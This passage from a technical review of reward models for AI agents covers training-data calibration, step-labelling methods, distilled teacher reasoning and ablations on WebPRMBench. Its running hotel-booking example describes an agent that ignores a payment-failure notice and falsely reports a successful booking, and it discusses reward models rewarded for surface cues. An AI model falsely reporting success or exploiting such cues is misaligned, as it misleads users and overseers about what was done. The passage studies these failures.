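If 100 runs have a score of 0.9 and 60 of them succeeded, their bin has a gap of 0.3.

Reward models trained on more than 20,000 runs generally chose better when they had more attempts to choose from. With fewer than 5,000 training runs, extra attempts could make the result worse. Shum and colleagues explain that each extra attempt is another chance for an unfamiliar failed run to receive a very high score, and one such error is enough to make the model choose wrongly. Beyond 25,000 training runs, selection improved little, but the scores kept getting better at separating successes from failures. The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training runs, about seven times as high as with 100,000.

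**Successes and failures.** Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successful to failed runs while keeping the total number fixed. They tested the resulting reward models on attempts by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Successes to failures in training | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Tasks solved, Flash | Tasks solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
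| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The ratio of successful to failed training runs has a large effect on calibration but little effect on selection. The percentage of tasks solved varies by at most 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 tasks, with no clear trend. The share of successes in the data explains much of this pattern. At a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of training runs are successes, whereas Max solves 67% of tasks on a single attempt. If the reward model's average score on Max's runs had stayed at 11%, the calibration error would have been at least 0.56, close to the 0.541 that Shum and colleagues measured.

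A change in the success rate alone multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every run. Moving from 1:8 to Max's rate of about 2:1 multiplies them by 16, so a score of 0.2 (odds of 0.25) should become 0.8 (odds of 4). All the scores change but keep their order, so the reward model picks the same attempt. This doesn't explain everything in the table, such as why calibration is better at 1:4 than at 1:2.

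Training the reward model on runs from both the agent under test and Claude Sonnet 4 gave a higher AUC than training on either source alone, for both Flash and Max. It also gave the best selection score for Flash (59.6%) but the worst for Max (70.2%, against 71.0% with Max's own runs). Training on SWE-rebench alone matched a mixture of three task collections in selection, with 61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max, but the mixture gave better calibration.

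Two reward models can score about the same on one of these measures and differ on others. Shum and colleagues trained two reward models on 20,000 runs each. Model A's training data had a 2:1 ratio and came from a mixture of agents and task collections, while model B's had a 1:4 ratio and came from one outside agent and one collection. Their selection gains were nearly equal, at 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but A's AUC was 0.095 higher and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Since the training data differed in several ways at once, the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

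A reward model can also have a good AUC or calibration error while relying on superficial cues. Shum and colleagues compute the AUC over runs from all tasks together, so a reward model can raise it by recognising easy tasks. The announcement-only model from the previous section is perfectly calibrated on its training data, because runs it scores 0.66 succeed 66% of the time. Its calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.17 only when failing agents start announcing success as often as successful ones.

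Run length also limits what a reward model can learn from the data. Pan and colleagues trained on runs of at most 32,000 tokens, as did Jain and colleagues. In Shum and colleagues' experiment, only 12.5% of the test runs fit within that length, while 99.5% fit within 128,000 tokens. Extending the reward model's limit from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens raised the share of tasks solved from 67.4% to 74.4%, partly because a reward model cannot pick a run that is too long for it to score.

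### Labels estimated from later success

Test results label only whole runs, so to label a step without asking a person, developers can estimate how often the agent succeeds after taking it. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, did this with a tree search. They first trained an agent to imitate expert runs on a quarter of their training tasks, which covered online shopping, simulated household chores and simulated science experiments. For each of the other tasks, the agent explored a tree of many possible continuations. Each node in the tree is a situation with an estimated value *V* and a number of visits *N*.

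The search repeats four operations. It selects a promising node, lets the agent propose up to five different actions there, plays each one through to the end of the task, and uses the results to update the values of the earlier nodes. If the new continuations have values V₁ to Vₖ, the update is

new V = (V × N + V₁ + … + Vₖ) / (N + k), and N increases by k

Suppose the hotel agent has opened the hotel's page, and this situation has a value of 0.5 after two visits. The agent proposes three actions: correcting the dates, reserving a room immediately and opening the reviews. Only the run that begins by correcting the dates ends in the right booking, so the three results are 1, 0 and 0. These runs bring the number of visits to five, and the new value is (0.5 × 2 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4.

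To decide where to continue, the search adds a bonus for rarely visited nodes:

V + 0.5 × √(log N(parent) / (1 + N(node)))

Each of the three new nodes has one visit, so each receives a bonus of about 0.45. This brings the total to about 1.45 for the corrected dates and 0.45 for each of the other two. The search therefore returns to the corrected dates and may not revisit the others for many rounds, even if opening the reviews failed only through bad luck.

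Xia and colleagues ran 40 rounds per task and dropped nodes with fewer than three visits. They then trained a language model with a numerical output to predict the remaining nodes' values by minimising the squared error. Three visits give only a rough estimate of a node's value. If each visit were an independent attempt with a true success rate of 50%, all three would have the same outcome a quarter of the time, and the label would be 0 or 1. Xia and colleagues note that more simulations could make the values more precise but would require more computation.

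The values also depend on which agent explores. A situation from which a weak agent always fails receives a low value even if a stronger agent would finish the task easily. Even so, values learned from a weaker agent can still help a stronger one. AgentRM learned only from situations that an 8-billion-parameter agent had reached, but by choosing among five attempts it raised a 70-billion-parameter agent's average score on nine kinds of task from 62.4 to 74.9. With the original 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5. A reward model trained on the outcomes of whole runs, 16 per task, reached 54.7. That comparison favours the tree-search labels, although the two reward models also calculate their scores differently.

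A simpler way to label a step is to restart the agent several times from the point just after it and record whether each run succeeds. Xi and colleagues used this Monte Carlo method as a baseline for their process reward model, AgentPRM. They labelled a step 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeded and 0 otherwise. If the agent succeeds from some point only 5% of the time, the step still has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56 of being labelled 1. At a success rate of 20%, the probability is already 0.97, so the label hardly distinguishes a poor step from an excellent one.

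AgentPRM itself uses temporal-difference labels, which combine the final outcome with the reward model's own current predictions. The method needs no extra continuations from each step. It compares the prediction M after each step with the one before:

δₜ = rₜ + γM(sₜ, aₜ) − M(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here rₜ is the reward at that step, which is zero until the end, and γ discounts later predictions. The label for a step is the previous prediction plus a weighted sum of the current and later changes, with the weight multiplied by γλ at each later step. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

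Take a run of three steps in which the model predicts a success rate of 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 after the second. For simplicity, let γ = 1 and let the outcome take the place of the last prediction. If the run succeeds, the changes at the second and third steps are 0.2 and 0.4, and the label for the second step is

0.4 + 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.98

If the run fails, the last change is −0.6, and the label for the same second step is

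0.4 + 0.2 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.03

With these settings, the outcome has a weight of 0.95ᵈ in the label, where *d* is the number of steps still to come, and the model's own predictions make up the rest. For example, if the model predicts 0.5 throughout the eight-step hotel run, the label for the first step is 0.85 when the booking succeeds and 0.15 when the card has expired, although the step is identical. The reward model learns roughly the average of these labels when many runs share the step. But if a situation occurs in only one run, its label largely reflects whatever happened later, and any unrelated detail of that run can become a cue.

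The labels also include the reward model's own predictions, so if the model already overrates runs with confident thoughts, part of that error enters its new training labels. The actual outcomes counteract the error, but they have the least influence at the beginning of long runs. In a 20-step run, the maximum for two of Xi and colleagues' three agent tasks, the predictions make up 62% of the first step's label.

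Xi and colleagues also train the model to predict each step's progress, and performance fell when they removed this part of the training. The Monte Carlo labelling method used 1.9 times as many tokens as the temporal-difference method for online shopping and 2.8 times as many for BabyAI, a game in which an agent follows instructions in a grid world. It also performed worse. In a beam search for the shopping tasks that kept eight candidates and tried eight actions from each, the success rate was 70.5% with the Monte Carlo labels and 76.0% with the temporal-difference labels. However, the Monte Carlo labels came from one initial run per task and the temporal-difference labels from 16, so some of the advantage may come from the greater variety of runs.

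### Labels from another model's judgment

When there are no tests or demonstrations, a model can label the steps. Developers may use a teacher model's written judgments or train a separate judge. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge for agents that learn to use unfamiliar software on tasks that another model invents. The judge, a fine-tuned version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, reads the whole trajectory, including all the intermediate screens, and finds the step where a run goes wrong. It marks each action as correct or incorrect, and counts actions as incorrect if they lead to failure or form redundant loops.

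A judge that reads the whole run can see the consequences of each action, which the agent could not know at the time. But if the judge misreads the ending, it can mislabel many steps. If it believes the closing message in the failed hotel run, it has no reason to mark any of the eight steps as incorrect. If it sees the red notice, it still has to decide which step was wrong. Clicking "Confirm" was sensible given what the agent could see, so a judge that blames the click teaches the agent to avoid confirming bookings. The mistake was to ignore the notice and report a booking.

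Marking loops as incorrect makes the label measure efficiency as well as task progress. An agent that opens the same menu twice wastes time but may still complete the task. The developer may want to encourage efficiency, but a reward model trained on such labels could learn to penalise repetition even when checking a page again is useful.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use the labels directly to train the agent. They push it away from the actions marked as incorrect. For those marked as correct, they reward new actions by their similarity to the approved one:

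reward = 1 if the type of action matches, otherwise 0, plus a similarity score between 0 and 1

For clicks, the similarity depends on the distance between the two positions on the screen, and for typing it depends on the overlap between the two texts. Suppose the judge approved a click on "12" in the hotel's calendar. An agent that types "12 March" into the date field sets the same date but loses the point for a matching action type. The formula measures how closely the agent follows an approved route and gives no credit for reaching the same result another way. The rejected alternatives in the WebPRM Collection have much the same problem, although the route there comes from a human demonstration rather than a model's verdict.

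The table below compares the sources of labels. The cues in the last column are inferred from how the labels are produced, and a given reward model may not have learned them.

| Source of the label | Main cost | Typical error | Cue that the error could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations with rejected alternatives | Training annotators, recording and reviewing runs | A valid alternative counts as wrong | Similarity to the human's habits; type of action; style of the added thoughts |
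| Tests that run the code | Preparing a working environment and tests for each task | A wrong patch passes narrow tests, or a sound patch fails strict ones | A declared fix for the reported example; similarity to the developer's patch |
| Tree search or repeated continuations | Many extra runs for each task or step | Too few attempts, or a weak agent, give a poor estimate | Situations that the exploring agent happens to handle well |
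| Temporal-difference estimates | Several complete runs per task | A good step in a failed run gets a low label; the model's own errors return as labels | Accidental details of single runs; features that the model already overrates |
| Another model's judgment of each step | Training the judge and having it read every run | The judge believes a false report or blames the wrong step | Confident closing messages; absence of repetition; similarity to an approved route |

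## How written reasoning is produced for reward models to learn from

A label records a verdict on a run or an action but not the reason for it. In reasoning distillation, a teacher model writes the reason. The usual method comes from reward models for chat. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to compare two answers to a question, first by imitating a teacher and then by reinforcement learning. Agent researchers have since adopted the same two stages.

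### The procedure

The starting point is a set of labelled examples. In each one, *x* is everything the reward model will read and *y* is the correct verdict, such as "answer A is better". The developers then take five steps:

1. Set aside a small part of the examples for distillation and keep the rest for reinforcement learning.
2. For each example in the small part, have the teacher write an analysis that ends in a verdict.
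3. Compare the verdict with *y*, and discard or repair the analyses that reach the wrong one. Some pipelines skip this step.
4. Fine-tune the smaller model, called the student, to produce the teacher's text when it reads *x*.
5. On the remaining examples, have the student write its own analyses, and reinforce those that end in the correct verdict.

Step 4 is supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher's text for an example consists of the tokens j₁, j₂, … and π is the probability that the student assigns to each token, training minimises

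loss = −(1/K) Σ Σ log π(jₗ | x, j₁, …, jₗ₋₁)

where the inner sum runs over the tokens of one text and the outer sum over the K examples. Every token has the same weight. Suppose a text has 300 tokens, one of which decides the verdict, and the student gives each token a probability of 0.5. The loss for this text is 300 × 0.69 = 208. Raising the probability of the deciding token to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.68, or about 0.3%. Most of what the student learns at this stage is therefore how the teacher writes an analysis.

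Step 5 changes the objective. The student now maximises

average of R − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is +1 if the student's verdict matches *y* and −1 if it does not. The second term is a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the student as it was at the end of distillation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the texts that the student writes. It is zero as long as the student has not changed. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001, so a divergence of 100 costs 0.1 points, compared with the 2 points between a right and a wrong verdict.

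To turn the rewards into updates, they use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The student writes seven analyses of the same example, and each one receives the advantage

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

which plays the role of Ψ in the update rule for reinforcement learning. If five of the seven verdicts are correct, the mean is 0.43 and the standard deviation 0.90. Each correct analysis then has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. If all seven verdicts are the same, the rewards do not differ and the example teaches the student nothing about correctness. The five correct analyses get equal credit, even if only two of them found a real difference between the answers and the other three were lucky.

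### RM-R1 and the comparison of chat answers

Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 pairs of answers for distillation and 64,000 for reinforcement learning, from public preference data on chat, safety, mathematics and code. They prompt the model to classify the question before it compares the answers. For a question that needs reasoning, such as a mathematics problem, the model first solves the problem and then checks both answers against its solution. For other questions, it lists criteria, weights them, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion. They call this a chain of rubrics.

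Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first version of every analysis. About 25% of these reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder chat questions. Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a corrected version of each, using the original prompt, the faulty analysis and the correct answer.

Chen and colleagues also found a superficial cue in the preference data before training. In one source, which made up about 30% of a large public dataset, the rejected answers consistently contained a marker that opens a turn in a chat, while the preferred answers did not. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns. They removed the whole source. Written reasoning would have been a poor safeguard against this cue. A teacher would probably have explained each preference by the content of the answers, and the student could still have learned to pick the verdict by looking for the marker.

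Chen and colleagues added the reinforcement stage because distilled models often overfit to patterns in the teacher's texts.

### WebArbiter and the choice between two actions

Zhang and colleagues applied the recipe to web agents. Their process reward model, WebArbiter, compares two candidate actions for the same step and decides which does more to complete the task. Its labels come from the WebPRM Collection, which labels the action a human demonstrator took as the better one. Of about 30,000 pairs, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 for distillation from o3 and the rest for reinforcement learning. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward of +1 or −1, the group size of seven and β are the same as for RM-R1 with these models.

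WebArbiter's input contains the instruction, the addresses of the starting and current pages, the earlier actions with the agent's thoughts, and the two candidates, each with its own thought. It also includes an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page that gives each element an identifier) but no screenshot.

The main addition is the order in which o3 analyses a step. It first derives principles from the instruction and the current page, then relates them to what is on the page, and only then compares the candidates. The principles can therefore change from step to step, unlike the checklist that the Web-Shepherd model writes from the instruction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent has to create a milestone in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The checklist includes finding the milestone option under "Project information", so Web-Shepherd selects a click on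 that menu. WebArbiter's principles include whether the action moves towards creating a milestone, and WebArbiter selects the "Issues" menu, which leads there directly.

In one training example, the instruction is to find the 2026 submission page on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The agent has already searched for "ICLR" and clicked the link to the homepage. The outline of the current page lists a "Home" link, a button for the year 2026, four buttons named "Dates", "Calls", "Guides" and "Organization", and the heading "ICLR 2026". The first candidate action is to click a "Call for Papers" link, with the thought that it would likely lead to the submission details. The second is to click an "About" link, with the thought that this section might contain links to those details. The label marks the first candidate as better.

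The student has to write its analysis in four fields. Zhang and colleagues publish the input and label for this example but not o3's text, so the last column below is invented for illustration.

| Field | What the prompt asks for | A possible text for this example |
|---|---|---|
| State | A summary of the page, the visible elements and the earlier steps | The agent is on the ICLR 2026 homepage and has not yet opened a page about submissions. |
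| Criteria | Criteria that suit the task, with weights | Progress towards the submission page (60%); the element exists on the page (40%) |
| Analysis | A comparison of the candidates by these criteria | A call for papers normally explains how to submit. An "About" page usually describes the conference in general. |
| Answer | The better response | Response 1 |

In distillation, the student learns to reproduce all four fields. In reinforcement learning, it writes them itself, and only the last one affects the reward.

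The example also shows how a student could reach the right verdict without looking at the page. The outline, at least as printed, has no "Call for Papers" or "About" link, and the closest element is the "Calls" button. Yet both thoughts begin with the claim that the agent can see the link in question. A model that ignored the page and compared the thoughts with the instruction would still choose correctly, and so would one that preferred "would likely lead" to "might contain". Differences of this kind may be common in the data, because the language model that wrote the thoughts for the human's choices had already seen the result of the action.

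Zhang and colleagues warn that distillation may lead the student model to overfit to superficial patterns. The model that also went through reinforcement learning did best in their tests.

### OS-Shepherd-100K, a corpus without human labels

RM-R1 and WebArbiter both start from labelled pairs, but Sun and colleagues had no labels for most of the runs they wanted a reward model to learn from. People had already spent roughly 800 hours labelling the 1,019 runs in their benchmark, or about 47 minutes per run. At that rate, labelling the 70,000 runs in their training corpus would have taken about 55,000 hours. For OS-Shepherd-100K, which they released in July 2026, they used strong vision-language models to write both the verdicts and the reasoning.

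The runs cover websites, Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and Android. Sun and colleagues collected some of them with agents from five model families (Claude, Gemini, GPT, Kimi and Qwen) and took others from open datasets. Several judges then scored each run. Each judge received the instruction, the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and a selection of screenshots, usually the last five. The judging prompt included a warning that claims of success or failure in the action history could be wrong. The judge wrote a brief explanation and a verdict of success or failure.

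The judges produced 321,631 verdicts, about four per run. Sun and colleagues kept a run only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed with the majority. About 85% of the runs passed, and the majority verdict became each run's label.

Each run also needed an explanation for the student to imitate. By default, Sun and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanation, because freely mixing the styles of different judges had made early training unstable. If Gemini had not scored the run or had disagreed with the label, they used the explanation of another judge that agreed with the label, so no reasoning in the corpus contradicts the label.

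A run can appear twice, once with a plain verdict and once with ratings of how efficiently the agent worked and how closely it followed the instruction. The 70,000 runs became 96,600 fine-tuning examples, of which 59% are successes. A second training stage, which targets false successes, uses about 3,100 more examples.

The judges' reported success rate varied by source, from 45% for Sun and colleagues' own web runs to 78% for the Ubuntu runs from OpenCUA, one of the open datasets. A reward model could therefore have predicted the label from the look of the desktop. Sun and colleagues balanced the final examples by platform and by label, which reduces this risk.

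The number of wrong labels that pass the agreement filter depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. For example, three judges might each wrongly accept 20% of the same 1,000 false successes.

| | All three accept (wrong label) | All three reject (right label) | Discarded | Wrong labels among runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 8 | 512 | 480 | 1.5% |
| The same 200 runs fool every judge | 200 | 800 | 0 | 20% |

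Sun and colleagues found that judges tend to fail on the same runs and to accept incomplete tasks, so the true error rate is probably well above what it would be if their errors were independent. They write that the retained labels proved reliable in practice, but they do not report an error rate from human checks.

The first row of the table shows a different problem. The filter removes runs on which judges disagree, and in this example those include nearly half of the false successes. These are the failures a reward model most needs in its training data. Sun and colleagues collected extra failed runs, but this does not restore the kinds of failure on which judges disagree.

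### Agent-RRM's reasoning, critique and score

A verdict of success or failure treats a run that went wrong at the last step like one that never got started. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, therefore trained a reward model, Agent-RRM, to produce three things for each trajectory: an analysis of the agent's reasoning, a short critique that names the flaws, and a score between 0 and 1 for overall quality. The critique is separate because the agent can read it and try again. For the failed hotel run, the output might be:

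- **Reasoning:** The last page still shows the booking summary and a notice about the card. There is no booking number, so the final report is false.
- **Critique:** The agent ignored the notice after clicking "Confirm". It should have told the user that the payment failed.
- **Score:** 0.4

Fan and colleagues' agents answer questions with tools such as web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader. To cover many kinds of error, the researchers sampled trajectories from eight models, most of them Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The teacher, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, wrote all three parts for each trajectory. The researchers fine-tuned the student, Qwen3-8B, on 28,000 of these judgments and trained it on another 90,000 by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

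The reinforcement stage is harder to define when the model gives a score. WebArbiter's verdict can be marked right or wrong against a human demonstration, but there is no independent record of whether a run deserves 0.4 or 0.6. Fan and colleagues write that the reinforcement stage refines the model's reasoning and calibrates its scores. The reference judgments for both stages come from the same teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. If calibration means moving closer to the teacher's scores, the student will become more consistent with the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong. The underlying questions have known answers, so a developer could at least check whether high scores go to runs that answered correctly.

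### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

The four pipelines differ in whether the teacher knows the answer before it writes, and in whether the label is independent of the teacher.

| Reward model | Teacher | Does the teacher see the label? | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then o3 | Claude apparently not; o3 yes, for the quarter that Claude got wrong | Existing preference data |
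| WebArbiter | o3 | Unclear | Human demonstrations |
| OS-Shepherd | Several judges, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Agreement among the judges |
| Agent-RRM | GPT-OSS-120B | The main text does not specify | Apparently the teacher's own judgment |

The entry for Claude is an inference. Chen and colleagues describe the teacher in general terms as justifying the preferred answer, but a model that already knew the answer would hardly have missed it a quarter of the time. For WebArbiter, the teacher was o3, and in Zhang and colleagues' notation it writes "given" both the input and the label. They publish the prompt for the finished reward model but not the one for o3, and they describe no check on o3's verdicts. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, chose correctly 81% of the time on pairs from the same family of websites in their benchmark. If o3 did no better without the label, about 1,900 of its 10,000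 analyses would have reached the wrong verdict. It therefore seems likely that o3 saw the label or that the researchers removed the incorrect analyses.

A teacher that sees the label can write a convincing case for it whether or not the evidence supports that label. In the hotel cancellation policy example, the human scrolled, so the data count an equally good click on the policy link as wrong. A teacher that knows the "right" answer has to find a fault in the click, perhaps that it leaves the booking page. The student then learns a false principle and may apply it to other links. A teacher that did not know the label might have chosen the click, and a filter would then have discarded the example.

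The label can also contain information that is missing from the input. Suppose the record of the failed hotel run stops before the screenshot with the red notice. A teacher given the failure label may write that the booking did not go through, although nothing in the record shows this. The student, which is not given the label, learns to make such statements without evidence.

Revealing the label keeps the difficult examples in the data. If Chen and colleagues had instead dropped Claude's wrong analyses, they would have lost about 2,200 examples, mostly hard chat questions. But those are also the questions where a model is most likely to need to be told the answer before it can justify it, so any rationalised reasoning in the data is probably concentrated there.

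Withholding the label and keeping only the correct verdicts avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Suppose a teacher understands 60 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 40. On average, half the guesses will be correct, so the filter will keep 80 analyses, a quarter of which rest on a guess. If the teacher had to pick the best of five actions instead of two, only 8 of the 40 guesses would be correct on average, and the share would fall to 8 of 68, or about 12%. Adding more actions to choose from therefore makes the verdict a better, though still indirect, check on the reasoning.

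Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since its reward depends on the verdict alone. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure of the finished WebArbiter that may result from this. An agent has to set the user's GitLab status to "Enjoying life". One candidate action clicks on element 6780, and the accompanying thought identifies it as the "Set status" option, which is actually element 6678. WebArbiter lists "correct element reference" among its principles but declares the reference valid without comparing it with the page, and it prefers this candidate because the thought fits the task so well. If the number had been right, the same analysis would have earned a reward of +1. Training therefore does little to make the model compare the reference with the page. The weights WebArbiter gives its three principles also add up to 110%, which suggests that the verdict does not come from a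 weighted calculation.

Even reasoning that supports a correct verdict can pass on a teacher's preferences. Chen and colleagues observed that Claude was better at considering safety, while o3 did better on hard tasks but tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety, so they used Claude first. However, o3 wrote the analyses for the harder chat questions, and the criteria and weights in them may reflect its preference for helpfulness over safety.

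Whether the second stage can correct such a bias depends on where the label comes from. WebArbiter's label comes from a human demonstration, so if a habit learned from o3 leads to a wrong choice, the student receives −1 and the habit weakens. OS-Shepherd's second stage compares the student's verdicts with labels the judges agreed on. If every judge was misled by the closing message of a failed run, the corpus includes that run as a success, with an explanation of why it succeeded, and a student that accepts the run earns the full reward.

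## Experiments that train with and without reasoning

A reward model trained on a teacher's reasoning may learn to judge whether an action advances the task, or it may only learn to write like the teacher. Either could produce a high score on familiar websites, where cues from the training data still work. Zhang and colleagues retrained WebArbiter with parts of its training recipe removed, a method called ablation, and tested each version on familiar and unfamiliar websites.

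### WebPRMBench

For these tests they built WebPRMBench, a set of 1,150 steps from web tasks, each with one right action and four wrong ones. It covers four environments:

- Mind2Web (707 steps) consists of human demonstrations on public websites.
- WebArena (201 steps) runs its own copies of sites such as a shop, a forum, GitLab and a map.
- WorkArena (212 steps) uses business software.
- AssistantBench (30 steps) sets open-ended tasks on live websites.

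WebArbiter's training pairs all come from the Mind2Web environment, so the benchmark's other three environments are new to it. The benchmark draws on successful agent runs that people had already checked. Annotators kept the shortest runs and removed detours. Several language models supplied the wrong actions, and rules and human reviewers discarded any that might also have worked. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognise clearly bad actions more than whether it can choose between two reasonable ones.

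The pairwise score is the share of right–wrong pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. The best-of-five score is the share of steps at which the model ranks the right action above all four others. A model that guessed at random on each pair would score 50% on pairwise and about 6% (½⁴) on best-of-five. Best-of-five also depends on how the errors are distributed, since ten misranked pairs can affect ten steps or only three.

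Zhang and colleagues report the unweighted average of the four environments, so the 30 AssistantBench steps count as much as the 707 from Mind2Web. A single AssistantBench step changes the overall average by 0.8 points.

They also argue that the type of action doesn't reliably indicate the right answer, which is nearly true. Typing makes up 20.3% of the right actions and 8.3% of the wrong ones, so by the formula for pairs, a model that always preferred typing would score 56%.

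### WebArbiter with parts removed

All versions in the table start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. The numbers are best-of-five scores in percent.

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 | 42.8 |
| Answers only, 10,000 examples | 60.8 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 39.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers only, full data | 60.9 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 55.8 |
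| Distilled reasoning, 10,000 examples | 63.4 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Distilled reasoning, then answers only on full data | 61.2 | 52.7 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 | 48.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a prompt to state principles | 88.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| Distilled reasoning without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 55.2 |
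| Full recipe | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |

**Reinforcement learning alone** more than doubles the score on Mind2Web but lowers it on WebArena, from 42.8% to 35.8%. The drop is 14 of 201 steps and could be chance, but the lack of improvement in new environments is clearer. The trained model gets about 331 more steps right than the untrained one on Mind2Web, and about 16 fewer right on the 443 steps from new environments. If training had made the model much better at recognising progress, it should have improved on those steps too.

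Reasoning from a teacher does not prevent this. The version that learned to write explanations without first stating principles has the best Mind2Web score in the table, but it averages 42.1% over the three new environments, slightly below the untrained model's 44.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a model makes up justifications for whichever action looks plausible. The full recipe reaches 69.6% on the same environments. Models trained only on answers average about 54% there when they use the full data, better than three of the four versions trained by reinforcement learning.

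The comparison on 10,000 examples is the cleanest test of distilled reasoning, because both versions learn from the same labelled pairs. The average best-of-five score rises from 54.0% to 60.3%, but the pairwise score only from 82.5% to 83.2%. Nearly two thirds of the best-of-five gain comes from WorkArena, which has 212 steps and 848 pairs. The answer-only model gets about 165 of these pairs wrong and the distilled model about 158, but the distilled model's errors fall on only 94 steps, compared with 128 for the answer-only model. This helps an agent that has to choose among five actions, and it fits the claim by Zhang and colleagues that distillation makes judgments more stable. It is weaker evidence that the distilled model recognises progress that the other model misses.

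Further training on answers alone lowers the distilled model's average from 60.3% to 58.5%, even though it adds about 20,000 labelled pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training brings back website-specific shortcuts. Shortcuts from Mind2Web should have raised the Mind2Web score, but it fell by 2 points. The WebArena score fell by 9 points, and scores in the other two environments rose slightly. Another possible reason is that the model learned to give its decision immediately and stopped writing the analysis that had helped it.

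### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as primarily an amplifier of what the model learned through distillation. Its share of the gain depends on the baseline. The full recipe scores 31.8 points above the untrained model, with 17.5 points from distillation and 14.3 from reinforcement learning. Training on answers alone, with 10,000 examples, achieves 11.2 of those 17.5 points. Compared with that answer-only model, the full recipe gains 20.6 points, of which distilled reasoning accounts for 6.3 and reinforcement learning for 14.3, or about 70%.

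The reinforcement stage also uses the roughly 20,000 pairs that distillation left out, so not all of its gain is due to the method. The version that followed distillation with training on answers instead of reinforcement also used the full data, but scored 16.1 points lower.

If reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning a model has already learned, it should have little effect on a model that hasn't learned any. The table below shows what reinforcement learning added to the untrained model and to the model that had learned principled reasoning.

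| Starting model | Change on Mind2Web | Change in the average of the three new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.2 → 86.0 | 44.0 → 35.8 |
| Distilled reasoning with principles | 63.4 → 89.5 | 59.2 → 69.6 |

The description does not fit Mind2Web, where reinforcement learning achieves nearly the full result without distillation. It fits the new environments better, because reinforcement learning helps only the distilled model there. Distillation seems to influence which habits the later training strengthens. This may not require a teacher, since prompting the model to state principles turns the loss in the new environments into a gain of 5 points.

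The ablations include the model distilled without principles only after reinforcement learning. Its score in the new environments before that stage would help to settle the question. If it was around 59%, like that of the model with principles, then reinforcement learning destroyed much of what the model had learned. If it was already 42%, the problem was the reasoning the model imitated.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the full recipe to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and the average rose to 76.7%. The gain came from Mind2Web and three additional AssistantBench steps. Scores fell by 1.5 points on WebArena and 4.8 points on WorkArena, so the higher average doesn't indicate better judgment on unfamiliar sites.

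### Predicting what an action will do

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) improves the answer-only reward model without teaching it to reason. The researchers trained a separate world model to predict how the page will change after an action. The world model earns a reward when another language model can use its prediction to tell the real next page from one that a different action would have produced. The researchers then added the prediction for each candidate action to the reward model's input and trained the reward model on answers alone.

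The average best-of-five score rose from 55.8% to 72.7%, only 1.9 points below WebArbiter. The two systems are nearly tied on Mind2Web and WebArena, but WebArbiter leads on WorkArena by 70.2% to 62.3%. The world model had already been trained on WebArena pages. Its predictions also raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, used as a reward model without further training, from 42.8% to 54.7%.

These results suggest that the answer-only model did badly partly because it lacked information about what the actions would do. Distilled reasoning may also help by making the model predict the consequences before it decides. The comparison is uneven, however, because the world model is an additional, newer model with 8 billion parameters.

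### Checklists, feedback and the form of the score

Kim and colleagues ran related ablations on the 3-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd. Its accuracy dropped substantially when they trained it without checklists, and also when they kept the checklists but left out the written feedback. The version without feedback is the closest to answer-only training.

Kim and colleagues also trained a version with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data. It did worse than the version that generates text, particularly on WebArena, which was outside the training distribution. They found that it made poor use of the checklist and was therefore less sensitive to task progress. But a Bradley–Terry model returns a number without writing feedback, so the two versions differ in both the form of the score and the presence of reasoning.

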